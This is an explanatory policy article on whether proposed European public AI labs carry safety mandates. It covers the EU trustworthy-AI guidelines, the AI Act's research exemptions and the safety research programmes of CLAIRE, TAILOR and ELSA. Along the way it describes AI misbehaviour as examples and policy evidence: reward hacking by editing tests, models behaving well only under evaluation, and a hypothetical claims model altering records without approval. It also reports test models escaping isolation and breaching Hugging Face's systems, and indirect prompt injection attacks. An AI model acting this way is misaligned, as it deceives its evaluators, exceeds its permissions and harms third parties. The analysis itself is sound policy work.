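# Safety and trustworthiness mandates in proposals for a European public AI lab

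## What "trustworthy AI" means in EU policy, and what a safety mandate would contain

A European public AI laboratory would be a research institution that trains and studies advanced AI models, with much of its funding from the EU or its member states. Researchers, think tanks, the European Commission and groups of national governments have proposed versions of one since 2018, and nearly all of them describe the AI they want as "trustworthy". The word has had an official meaning in EU policy since 2019, but that meaning applies to AI systems, not laboratories, so it does not settle what founders who call their lab trustworthy have promised it will do.

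On 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen made the political promise behind the current projects in *Europe's Choice* (2024), her programme for a second term as Commission President. She proposed a European AI Research Council to pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together.

A few lines earlier, von der Leyen writes that Europe already leads in making AI safer and more trustworthy, and that it must now focus on leading in innovation. She seems to treat trustworthiness as largely achieved, and she gives the council no safety task in her sentence about it. Two projects have followed. In November 2025, the Commission began the pilot phase of RAISE, a virtual institute for AI research. On 2 December 2026, seven member states announced a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, as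 Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.

A safety mandate is a binding written commitment to do safety research, to apply safety rules to a lab's own models, or both. Whether a European public AI lab has such a mandate matters for safety, and the EU's official definition of trustworthy AI is the natural place to look for one.

### The seven requirements

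The definition comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the Commission set up in June 2018. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on a first draft. In the summary that the European Commission gives in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a system has to meet seven requirements to deserve the name. A year later the group turned the requirements into a questionnaire for developers, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Put together, the guidelines and the questionnaire come to this:

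| Requirement | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system; guard against over-reliance and manipulation; train the people who supervise the system; provide a "stop button" or another safe way to abort |
| Technical robustness and safety | Assess possible attacks, faults and misuse; red-team the system (have people attack it on purpose); monitor its accuracy and whether it meets its intended goals; prepare a fall-back plan |
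| Privacy and data governance | Protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of all data, and control who has access |
| Transparency | Keep records that make results traceable; explain decisions in terms that suit the person concerned; state what the system can and cannot do |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoid unfair bias; make the system accessible to people with disabilities; involve those it affects |
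| Societal and environmental well-being | Weigh the effects on the environment, on work and skills, and on society and democracy |
| Accountability | Make algorithms, data and design processes open to audit; manage risks; offer redress |

Most of this suits a finished product with a known use. The expert group's examples are recommender systems, predictive policing and financial risk analysis, and it asks developers to define risks "in each specific use case". A hospital buying a triage tool can answer nearly every question, but a laboratory training a model for uses that nobody has yet listed will find many of them hard to answer. This is partly because the group finished its work in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

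The questionnaire also does little to bind developers. They assess themselves, and may pick the elements that seem relevant to their system and add others as they see fit. A "no" has no consequence, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. More important for a laboratory, all seven requirements describe properties of a system or of the process around it, so a developer could satisfy every one without doing any safety research. The group's job was to write ethics guidelines, not a research programme. A lab's founders can therefore promise trustworthy AI in the full official sense without including any safety research in the lab's mandate.

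### The law beside the guidelines

The binding rules are in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which regulates AI systems by risk level (The Brussels Times, *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*, 2026). The Act's preamble includes the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Act's research exemptions largely determine how far its legal duties apply to a public lab.

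Much of what a public lab would build falls under the Act's term "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly assessment of the most capable systems, uses a similar but non-legal definition of models that can perform a wide range of tasks rather than one function, according to the CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026).

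The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer), though the developer can argue that it does not. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^25 FLOP.

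The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the Act. It can also test models itself, so it might use a public lab's research as well as supervise the lab.

### Alignment, interpretability and evaluation

The research that the seven requirements leave out falls mostly into three fields. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists example projects funded by Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic funder that also uses the Commission's term "trustworthy AI".

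Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A standard problem is reward hacking. Suppose a developer trains a coding model by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can earn the reward by fixing the program or by editing the tests, and training strengthens whichever behaviour it finds. The projects on the list include "Preventing Reward Hacking at Inference-Time with Reinforcement Learning". Inference time is when a trained model is running.

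Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. For example, if a model scores well on a mathematics exam whose questions were in its training data, the score may measure recall. A remembered solution looks just like a derived one, but the model's internal computations might show the difference. "Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination", also on the list, is about this problem.

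Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or failing safeguards. Research on evaluation includes checking whether the tests measure what they are meant to. The list includes a project called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models", named after the idea that factory workers worked differently because researchers were watching them. An evaluator can look for such an effect by giving a model the same task with and without the usual signs of a test and comparing what it does.

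### A model that behaves well only under test

That effect is a good test case for the seven requirements because it is no longer hypothetical. According to the press release for the International AI Safety Report, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. The press release does not say how often this happens, so the following case is invented.

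Suppose a public lab trains a model that a benefits agency uses to process claims. The model may draft changes to a claimant's record, but a caseworker has to approve each one. The model always waits for approval in the lab's tests, but at the agency, where the queue is long and nothing in its input resembles a test, it sometimes changes records without approval. Would a developer who had followed the seven requirements discover this?

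The best chance lies in technical robustness and safety. Under that heading the expert group wants systems to "behave reliably and as intended", which is close to a statement of what alignment research is for. The questions that follow do less well:

- Did the developer red-team the system? Yes, and the model passed, because red-teaming is a test too.
- Is there a mechanism for noticing when the system has changed enough to need a new safety review? Yes, but the model has not changed, only its surroundings have.
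- Is there a duplicate or parallel system in case of faults? If the duplicate is a copy of the same model, it has the same fault. A conventional program that blocks every unapproved write would work, and the group does mention conventional back-ups as an option.
- Is there a process for monitoring whether the system meets its intended goals? This would find the problem if the monitoring continues in live use and someone has thought to log writes to the record.
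- Did the developer test whether "specific contexts or conditions" affect reproducibility? A shrewd developer could count being under test as such a condition. The group does not suggest it, and in 2020 there was little reason to.

Whether human oversight catches the problem depends on the kind of oversight. The expert group distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision cycle, from a human on the loop, who can intervene during design and then monitors the system in operation. A caseworker who sees every change before it takes effect will catch the bad ones, but in this case the model has found a way around that check. A supervisor watching the overall flow of claims may see nothing odd for months, and so have no reason to press the stop button, even though it works.

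Transparency and accountability help mainly afterwards. Good logs allow an investigator to reconstruct what happened, and redress matters to the claimant whose payment stopped. An auditor who reruns the lab's tests, though, will get the lab's results. Asking the model to explain itself is not much safer, since its account of a decision may not match the computation that produced it. (Schmidt Sciences funds several projects on this gap, under the name "faithfulness".)

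The other three requirements, on privacy, fairness and societal well-being, address different harms, and meeting them would expose this one only by chance. For example, the expert group recommends monitoring for discrimination during use. If the unapproved changes mostly affected people of one nationality, an agency that did this might trace the pattern back to the model.

So a developer could truthfully answer "yes" to almost every relevant question and still release this model. The expert group asks whether a procedure exists, but the method used in this one does not work. Better methods have to come from research. Alignment researchers would try to train models that never start to behave differently in tests than in use. Interpretability researchers would look for signs inside the model that it is treating an input as a test, and evaluation researchers would build tests that it cannot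 distinguish from ordinary work. A lab with a safety mandate would employ people to do at least some of this research.

### The same phrase as a research programme

"Trustworthy AI" can still have a specific meaning. Schmidt Sciences uses the term for a research programme with three aims. The first is to characterise and forecast misalignment, which the funder describes as models learning "effective goals that fail under distribution shift, pressure, or extended interaction". (Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from those in training, as in the benefits agency.) The second is to develop measurements and interventions that generalise, including interventions that control what AI systems learn as well as what they say. The third covers the risks of many AI systems interacting and the oversight of systems with superhuman capabilities, whose answers people cannot directly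 check for correctness or safety.

That last item shows how much the two uses of "trustworthy AI" now differ. Human oversight in the 2019 guidelines depends on a person who can recognise a bad decision when they see it, while Schmidt Sciences is funding research into what to do when no one can.

Schmidt Sciences argues that current evaluations often fail where people need them most: in long interactions, when a model uses tools, or when developers optimise against the test. It also considers many of them brittle and easy to "train to". It wants evaluations with construct validity, meaning that a test measures the property it is meant to measure, and predictive validity, meaning that the result predicts behaviour in use. The lab's tests in the benefits case had no predictive validity, and none of the seven requirements obliged anyone to check. The funder's research agenda, *The Science of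 Trustworthy AI* (2026), goes further and states that "we lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy". Schmidt Sciences and von der Leyen are largely talking about different things, which helps explain how she can suggest that Europe has the matter in hand.

Leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but Schmidt Sciences thinks their commercial incentives for basic safety science are often weaker than their incentives to improve products, especially where the benefits are diffuse or far off. It therefore treats such science as a global public good that needs outside money, and its own answer is philanthropy. European advocates of a public lab could use almost the same argument for government funding, but only if the lab does this research instead of spending its budget on catching up with American models.

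Some Europeans already use "trustworthy AI" in the research sense. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that campaigns for a "CERN for AI", calls it "an unsolved challenge" and says that Europe cannot rely on foreign firms or regulation alone to solve it.

The comparison is limited because Schmidt Sciences is a funder and trains no frontier models, so it does not have to decide how to handle a dangerous model of its own. A public lab that built large models would need a plan for that as well as a research agenda.

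### Five tests for a safety mandate

"Trustworthy AI" can mean a product checklist or a research programme, so each case has to be judged on what the label covers. The five tests below were made for this comparison, and no EU institution has adopted them. They are separate because a lab can easily pass one and fail another. For example, it could fund excellent interpretability research but release its own models with no safety rules.

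The best evidence of a safety mandate is a binding document, such as a statute, a grant agreement or the text of a funding call. A think tank's blueprint counts only as a proposal. A press release that omits safety is very little evidence that a mandate is absent, because founders often write the detailed mandate later. The right finding in that case is "not shown", which is weaker than "no".

1. Agenda: is there a safety research agenda? To pass, the lab needs a written list of problems in alignment, interpretability or evaluation that is specific enough to exclude things. Schmidt Sciences' agenda would pass, since a reviewer can use it to judge whether a project is in scope. A commitment to "trustworthy, human-centric AI" would not, because almost any AI project fits it.

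2. Resources: has anyone reserved money, computing time or posts for that agenda? A pass needs a figure that the lab may spend only on safety research. The total budget is no evidence, however large, because safety researchers then compete for chips with the team training the next model. Philanthropic practice shows what an earmark looks like. In its 2026 call for this programme alone, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, or of $1 million to $5 million, for one to three years. For a separate pilot, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, it offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models.

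3. Duties: does the lab have safety duties for its own models? Here a pass means a written rule about what the lab must do before it trains or releases a model, with a trigger and a consequence, such as "no release if the model exceeds this score on that test". A promise to fill in the expert group's questionnaire falls short for the reasons already given. Duties under the AI Act are a floor. Where they apply, the lab would carry them with no mandate of its own, so they need separate treatment from anything its founders have added.

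4. Oversight: who checks? A lab passes if a named body outside its management can see the models and the test results and has the power to delay or stop a release. A scientific advisory board that the directors appoint and are free to ignore does not count, though it may well give good advice.

5. Sharing: must the lab share what it finds? The evidence for a pass is an obligation to hand over safety findings, including failed tests and incidents, to people outside the lab. Publishing open weights is a different matter. It lets anyone download, run and modify the trained model, and outside researchers can learn a good deal from that, but a lab could publish its weights and keep its worst test results in a drawer. A rule that lets the lab withhold dangerous details from the public still passes if the AI Office or a similar authority receives them.

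## How the AI Act would apply to a public AI lab

The AI Act has no category for public laboratories, so a publicly funded lab has the same duties as a company doing the same work. Nearly all of those duties depend on whether the lab has put a model on the market. A lab that trains models and keeps them in-house may therefore have very few duties under the Act, however capable the models are.

Two non-binding documents help interpret the Act. One is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. The other is the Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

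The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It amends no article between 50 and 56, so Articles 51, 53 and 55 keep their 2024 wording. It also leaves the research exemptions and the definition of a provider unchanged.

Two of the changes would matter to a public lab. First, the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The legislators add in the preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a lab's signature is useful evidence of compliance but not proof. Second, the AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. A lab that offered a chatbot built on its own model would therefore mostly answer to the AI Office for both.

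### Is a lab that gives its model away a provider?

The AI Act would almost certainly apply to a public AI lab. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a provider can be a public authority, an agency or any other body, whether or not it charges. But a developer of a general-purpose model becomes a provider only by placing the model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", and a non-profit lab might argue that its activity is not commercial.

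Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, interprets "commercial activity" using the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. (He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.) Under the Blue Guide, non-profits can carry out commercial activities, and whether they do depends on how regularly they supply the product, what it is and what they intend. A university team that uploads one model alongside a paper has a decent argument that its activity is not commercial, but a lab that releases a new model every year so that European companies can build on it has almost none.

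The structure of the Act also suggests that it would cover a lab that releases its models for free. Article 53 has an exception for free and open-source models, which would be nearly pointless if the Act did not apply to free models anyway. The Commission's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market. The Act also has no equivalent to a sentence in the preamble of the EU's 2024 product liability directive, which, as Pistillo notes, treats free software from non-profits as non-commercial unless the supplier takes money or personal data for it.

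A lab is also unlikely to be exempt because its models are small. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens just exceeds it.

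If several institutes build a model together, the guidelines usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider. The members of a multinational lab would benefit from agreeing on who the provider will be before training starts, because the coordinator would bear the legal duties for all of them.

### When the research exemption applies

The Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed" and deployed for "the sole purpose" of scientific research and development, for as long as that remains their only purpose. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity, including by commercial developers, that takes place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

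Most of the difficulty lies in two words of Article 2(6), "specifically" and "sole". Pistillo reads both strictly, so a lab that trained one model for both its own scientists and partner hospitals would lose the exemption. He also points out that the Act's preamble contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until deployment. The Act defines neither term.

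To fill this gap, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. He thinks that "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour) and models trained for interpretability research would count as scientific, while work on using chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

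The analogy with chemicals is weakest for the kind of lab that European politicians have in mind. No obvious number of FLOP corresponds to a tonne, and Pistillo himself cites the Large Hadron Collider at CERN as an example of science on a vast scale. A "CERN for AI" could fairly claim to be both enormous and scientific. If scale can't distinguish scientific research, only purpose is left, and purpose is hard to judge because a learning method that a lab discovers out of curiosity may be used in a product a year later. Still, a lab that trained very large models only to study them, and did nothing else with them, would have a good claim to the exemption in Article 2(6).

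A public AI lab would probably lose its claim to the AI Act's scientific research exemption if it published its models' weights. Legal scholars whom Pistillo cites argue that a public release is unlikely to have scientific research as its sole purpose, since anyone can use the model for anything. So a lab committed to open weights should plan to meet the Act's full duties for every model it releases.

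The Act may also apply before release, when staff start using a trained model themselves. Under the Act, a developer can put a system into service "for own use". Pistillo argues that once a lab builds its model into such a system, for example a coding assistant for its engineers, the model counts as placed on the market and the duties begin. But the Act's preamble exempts a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research lab's coding assistant seems to meet these conditions, but a tool that ranks its job applicants does not. Whether the duties apply to internal use remains an open question, as Pistillo acknowledges.

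### What Articles 53 and 55 require

A lab that places a general-purpose model on the market has up to eight duties. The first four in the table come from Article 53 and the last four from Article 55.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
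| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | No | No | Yes |
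| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exception applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and the lab publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. A lab that released its weights only to researchers as a precaution would therefore not qualify, and would have more paperwork than one that released them openly.

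The exception also removes the Article 53 requirement most relevant to safety, which is to document how the lab tested the model and what it found. The copyright and data summary requirements still apply. A public lab could therefore publish the weights of a model below the threshold without having any test results ready for the AI Office.

Above the threshold, open models are no longer exempt from any of the duties. Article 51 tests whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that they do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Some public projects may come close. Whether the 400-billion-parameter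 model planned under the Frontier AI Grand Challenge would cross the threshold depends on how much training data its developers use.

### The safety chapter of the Code

Article 55 is less than a page long, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the detail. The chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a "Safety and Security Framework" that describes how it will keep the risks from its models acceptable.

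Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The lab also has to look for other systemic risks from its model, for example to public health or fundamental rights. The listed sources of risk include a model's ability to automate AI research, an ability likely to interest a lab that wants its models to do science.

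The framework covers models in development as well as those on the market or in use, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, and signatories must finish a full assessment before placing a model on the market. During training, they run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. Pistillo notes that signatories also commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This is a real stopping rule, though each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself.

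Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A public lab with in-house evaluators would still need outside ones unless one of these exceptions applied.

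The AI Office receives the framework and, for each model, a report on the evaluations and the reasons for going ahead. The report also states how the lab has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and which techniques it plans to use over the next six months. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The public gets at most a summary of the framework and the model reports.

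### Harm before release: the Hugging Face break-in

All of this assumes that the lab has put a model on the market or is preparing to. In July 2026, a model that was neither on the market nor being prepared for it caused serious damage during testing.

OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

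Before its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It later asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, so the outside review did not cover the earlier weeks.

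Suppose a European public lab had trained the same model only to study what such models can do, and the same thing had happened. Would the lab have broken the AI Act?

The AI Act would probably not apply to a public AI lab that is testing a model and has placed nothing on the market. Articles 53 and 55 do not bind such a lab. If the model's sole purpose was research, Article 2(6) exempts the model from the Act entirely. If a court found that the lab also intended to develop products, Article 2(8) would still exempt the testing.

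The escape from a laboratory test onto Hugging Face's servers does not seem to count as "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover. A lawyer for Hugging Face might argue that it does count, because the company's servers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which a developer runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody at the lab planned a trial on Hugging Face.

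The lab might not have to report incidents to the AI Office, because that duty also falls on providers. It could train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and stay outside Article 55, provided that it did not share the model and used it only for science.

### How much of the gap other rules fill

The best reply is that few public labs would be in this position. Europe wants models that its companies and public services can use, and a lab that signs the Code and intends to release a model must, long before the release, test it during training and stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its framework should arguably have covered the July model, even though the company never meant to sell it. The gap would mostly not affect a lab that produced models only for the market.

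That leaves out a lab that sells and publishes nothing, which has little reason to sign a code for providers. It also leaves out the research models of a lab that does both. These may well be riskier than the models the lab releases, because researchers often remove a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do, as OpenAI did.

Article 2(8) still requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, and the preamble, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also holds researchers to recognised ethical and professional standards. Data protection law would apply if the agents reached personal data, and Hugging Face could sue for its losses. Criminal law would be hard to apply, because the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers intentional access, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the lab intended it. The EU's cybersecurity directive,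 NIS2, is more relevant because it requires organisations to manage the risks to their own networks, but among research bodies it mainly covers those that aim to exploit their results commercially.

The reply is about half right, because these laws give victims some remedies and labs some reason to be careful, but they mostly apply after harm has occurred. None of them requires a lab to assess how dangerous a model is before turning off its safeguards, or to let an outsider check the test environment.

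Abolishing the exemption would be a mistake, because safety researchers need it too. Someone who trains a small deceptive model to study deception should not have to treat it as a product. As a narrower fix, the lab's founders could, without waiting for the EU to amend the Act, write into the lab's statute that the duties of Article 55 apply to any model above a set amount of compute or capability, whether or not the lab plans to release it.

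### What "AI Act compliant" promises

The AI Act places substantial safety duties on a lab that releases a model above the threshold. The lab must look for severe risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents to an authority that can impose fines (up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*). Complying would partly satisfy the tests for duties, oversight and sharing. An open model below the threshold requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the Act may require nothing for a model that never leaves the lab.

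The lab does not have to do safety research in any of these cases. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, but not to improve on them. A lab could hire contractors to run the best available tests, apply the usual safeguards and file honest reports without employing any alignment or interpretability researchers. It could also release a model that behaved well only under test, like the one at the benefits agency, and still comply if no existing test could reveal this.

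## The research community's proposals: CLAIRE, ELLIS and the "AI moonshot"

The AI Act does not require safety research, so a public lab will do it only if its founders include it in the lab's mandate. European AI researchers called for a public lab years before the Commission did, but their main proposal does not mention safety research. EU-funded networks from the same community have had detailed research agendas, mostly on robustness and privacy, but their budgets have been thousands of times smaller than the one proposed for the lab.

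The first calls for a pan-European AI project on the scale of CERN or Airbus came in 2017, as Renda notes in *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 24 April 2018, machine learning researchers published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which led to the ELLIS network. A second group, CLAIRE (the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, now called CAIRNE), started that June and has pressed for a "CERN for AI" ever since. In November 2023 it joined euRobotics, an association of robotics firms and institutes, in proposing an "AI moonshot".

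### What the moonshot asks for

CLAIRE and euRobotics' three-page *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls for Europeans to have "trustworthy European alternatives" to generative AI systems from elsewhere, such as ChatGPT, by the end of the decade. The two associations want a central hub with large-scale computing, data collections, and "experimentation and testing facilities". Scientists would work there for a fixed time and then return to a wider network of AI centres.

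The "AI moonshot" proposal puts the cost at roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or about €16.7 billion a year, which is twelve times CERN's annual budget. It does not divide the total between chips, salaries and research, so it gives no figure for safety.

CLAIRE and euRobotics define "trustworthy" by the EU's seven criteria and apply the word to general-purpose generative AI, but they say today's systems are not trustworthy. The goal is harder than it sounds because the hub would have to get language models to meet criteria that the expert group wrote with finished products in mind. CLAIRE and euRobotics do not list the research problems this would involve.

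Robots are the closest thing to a priority in the "AI moonshot" proposal. Its subtitle refers to systems "for Safe Physical Interaction with the Real World", and the associations think trustworthiness matters most when a model acts physically. Someone may notice a chatbot's written mistake in time, but a robot running on the same model can injure the person next to it.

The word "alignment" appears once in the three pages, as "alignment with shared values" in a list of benefits to society, and does not refer to alignment research. "Interpretability" and "evaluation" do not appear. However, the testing facilities could house evaluation research, and the transparency criterion gives some reason to study how models reach their answers. The associations also mention "badly made or malevolent AI" as a challenge too important to leave to companies, but do not say whether they mean malicious users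 or models with bad goals of their own.

A three-page pitch to politicians has little room for a research programme, so these omissions are weak evidence. But CAIRNE's leaders did not fill the gap when they returned to the subject in February 2026. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, complain that the Commission has taken over the phrase "CERN for AI" for projects that look nothing like CERN. They list six attributes that a real one would need:

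- an international treaty
- independence from industry, single states and the Commission
- a governing body with a scientific and a political delegate from each country
- stable long-term funding
- a single site
- a steady exchange of scientists with member states

None of the six is about safety, although several would help a safety mandate. A treaty could contain binding rules on testing and release, and long-term public money suits research with no commercial pay-off. But a treaty could equally protect a lab with no safety rules.

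The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* is more pessimistic, predicting that a lab pitched as sovereign or trustworthy will become one more lab building models, two or three generations behind the leaders unless the leaders pause. The moonshot is exposed to this objection because its stated goal is to produce alternatives to American models. Its managers would know by 2030 whether they had produced a rival to ChatGPT, but it would be much easier to argue about whether their models were trustworthy, so staff would probably put their resources into the goal where success was visible.

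### Trustworthiness in the choice between options

By mid-2024 the moonshot was competing with other proposals. Renda's paper for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, compared six: the moonshot, his own "Mission IT" of 2019, a European language model, a CERN-like institute for AI in science, a fund for public digital infrastructure, and a generative AI mission. His table has columns for each proposal's instrument, goal, main actions, timeframe and budget, but none for safety.

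All six proposals promised trustworthiness, so it could not help anyone choose between them. Renda treats this shared promise as a sign that they are compatible and merges them into one plan, costing €100–120 billion over seven years. But he finds that they contain "very little on which technological innovations would be needed to achieve trustworthiness". The plan for a European language model comes closest to addressing this, with research into ethics, transparency and privacy. An approach to risk management is also among the things he finds missing.

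Renda reports one research idea, from members of the TAILOR network. They argued that generative models lack safeguards because they hallucinate, and that American researchers, who depend heavily on big technology companies, had lost interest in reasoning. They concluded that Europe could lead by combining neural networks with explicit logic. The claim about American research is much weaker now, because American companies have since released many "reasoning" models. But those models reason in generated text, and nothing guarantees that one step follows from the last, so TAILOR's case for logic is still open. Renda does not endorse the idea and would use a portfolio of competing projects to test it.

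He would link the new institution to the EU AI Office, mainly to spread good practice and help companies adopt AI. He does not propose that it should test models for the Office. The only proposal he cites with safety research as a central purpose is Eliot Jones's for a global "CERN for AI", which would promote or research safer AI. He mentions it in a footnote and leaves it out of the comparison because it is not focused on Europe.

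### TAILOR: logic as a route to trust

The same community has had to be more specific when applying for grants. In March 2020 the Commission chose four networks of AI research centres, which would share €50 million with a support project (Linköping University, 2020). The university coordinated one of the networks, TAILOR, which ran from September 2020 to August 2024. It had 54 partners in 20 countries, according to CORDIS, the Commission's research database.

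According to CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, TAILOR's founders believed that trustworthy AI requires combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. In a system that recommends drug doses, for example, a neural network learns from past patients how a new one is likely to respond, and an optimiser searches for the dose with the best expected result. A reasoning component then rejects any dose that breaks a written rule, such as one about kidney disease, even if the network is wrong about the patient.

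The partners pursued this in five basic research programmes, on subjects including common formalisms for learning and reasoning, and how systems should decide to act. TAILOR's draft *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* divides trustworthy AI into explainability, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. The network also produced a handbook of technical terms, published more than 100 scientific articles in its first 18 months, and founded a doctoral academy with the three other networks and the support project.

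*TAILOR*, a page by partner university VUB, lists the project as finished on 31 August 2024. Any work its members have done since 2025 has had other funding, and it is unclear whether any single project took over the agenda.

### ELSA: guarantees before promises

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is closer to a safety programme. It began in September 2022 with 26 founding members and built on the ELLIS network. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, coordinated it. PAL Robotics, a robot maker that took part, puts the funding at €7.4 million, which is about what the moonshot would spend in four hours.

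ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), sets out three "grand challenges": robustness, private collaborative learning and human oversight. It takes a security engineer's approach, in which researchers must define who might attack a system and what the attacker can change before they can state exactly what "robust" or "private" means and try to prove that the system meets that definition.

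The network's best-known warning is about indirect prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's private data elsewhere. The language model receives the request and the page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from someone else's. ELSA researchers demonstrated such attacks, including on Microsoft's Bing Chat despite its apparent filters, and alerted the companies. ELSA traces the flaw to mixing data with instructions, which security researchers had known for decades to make systems insecure.

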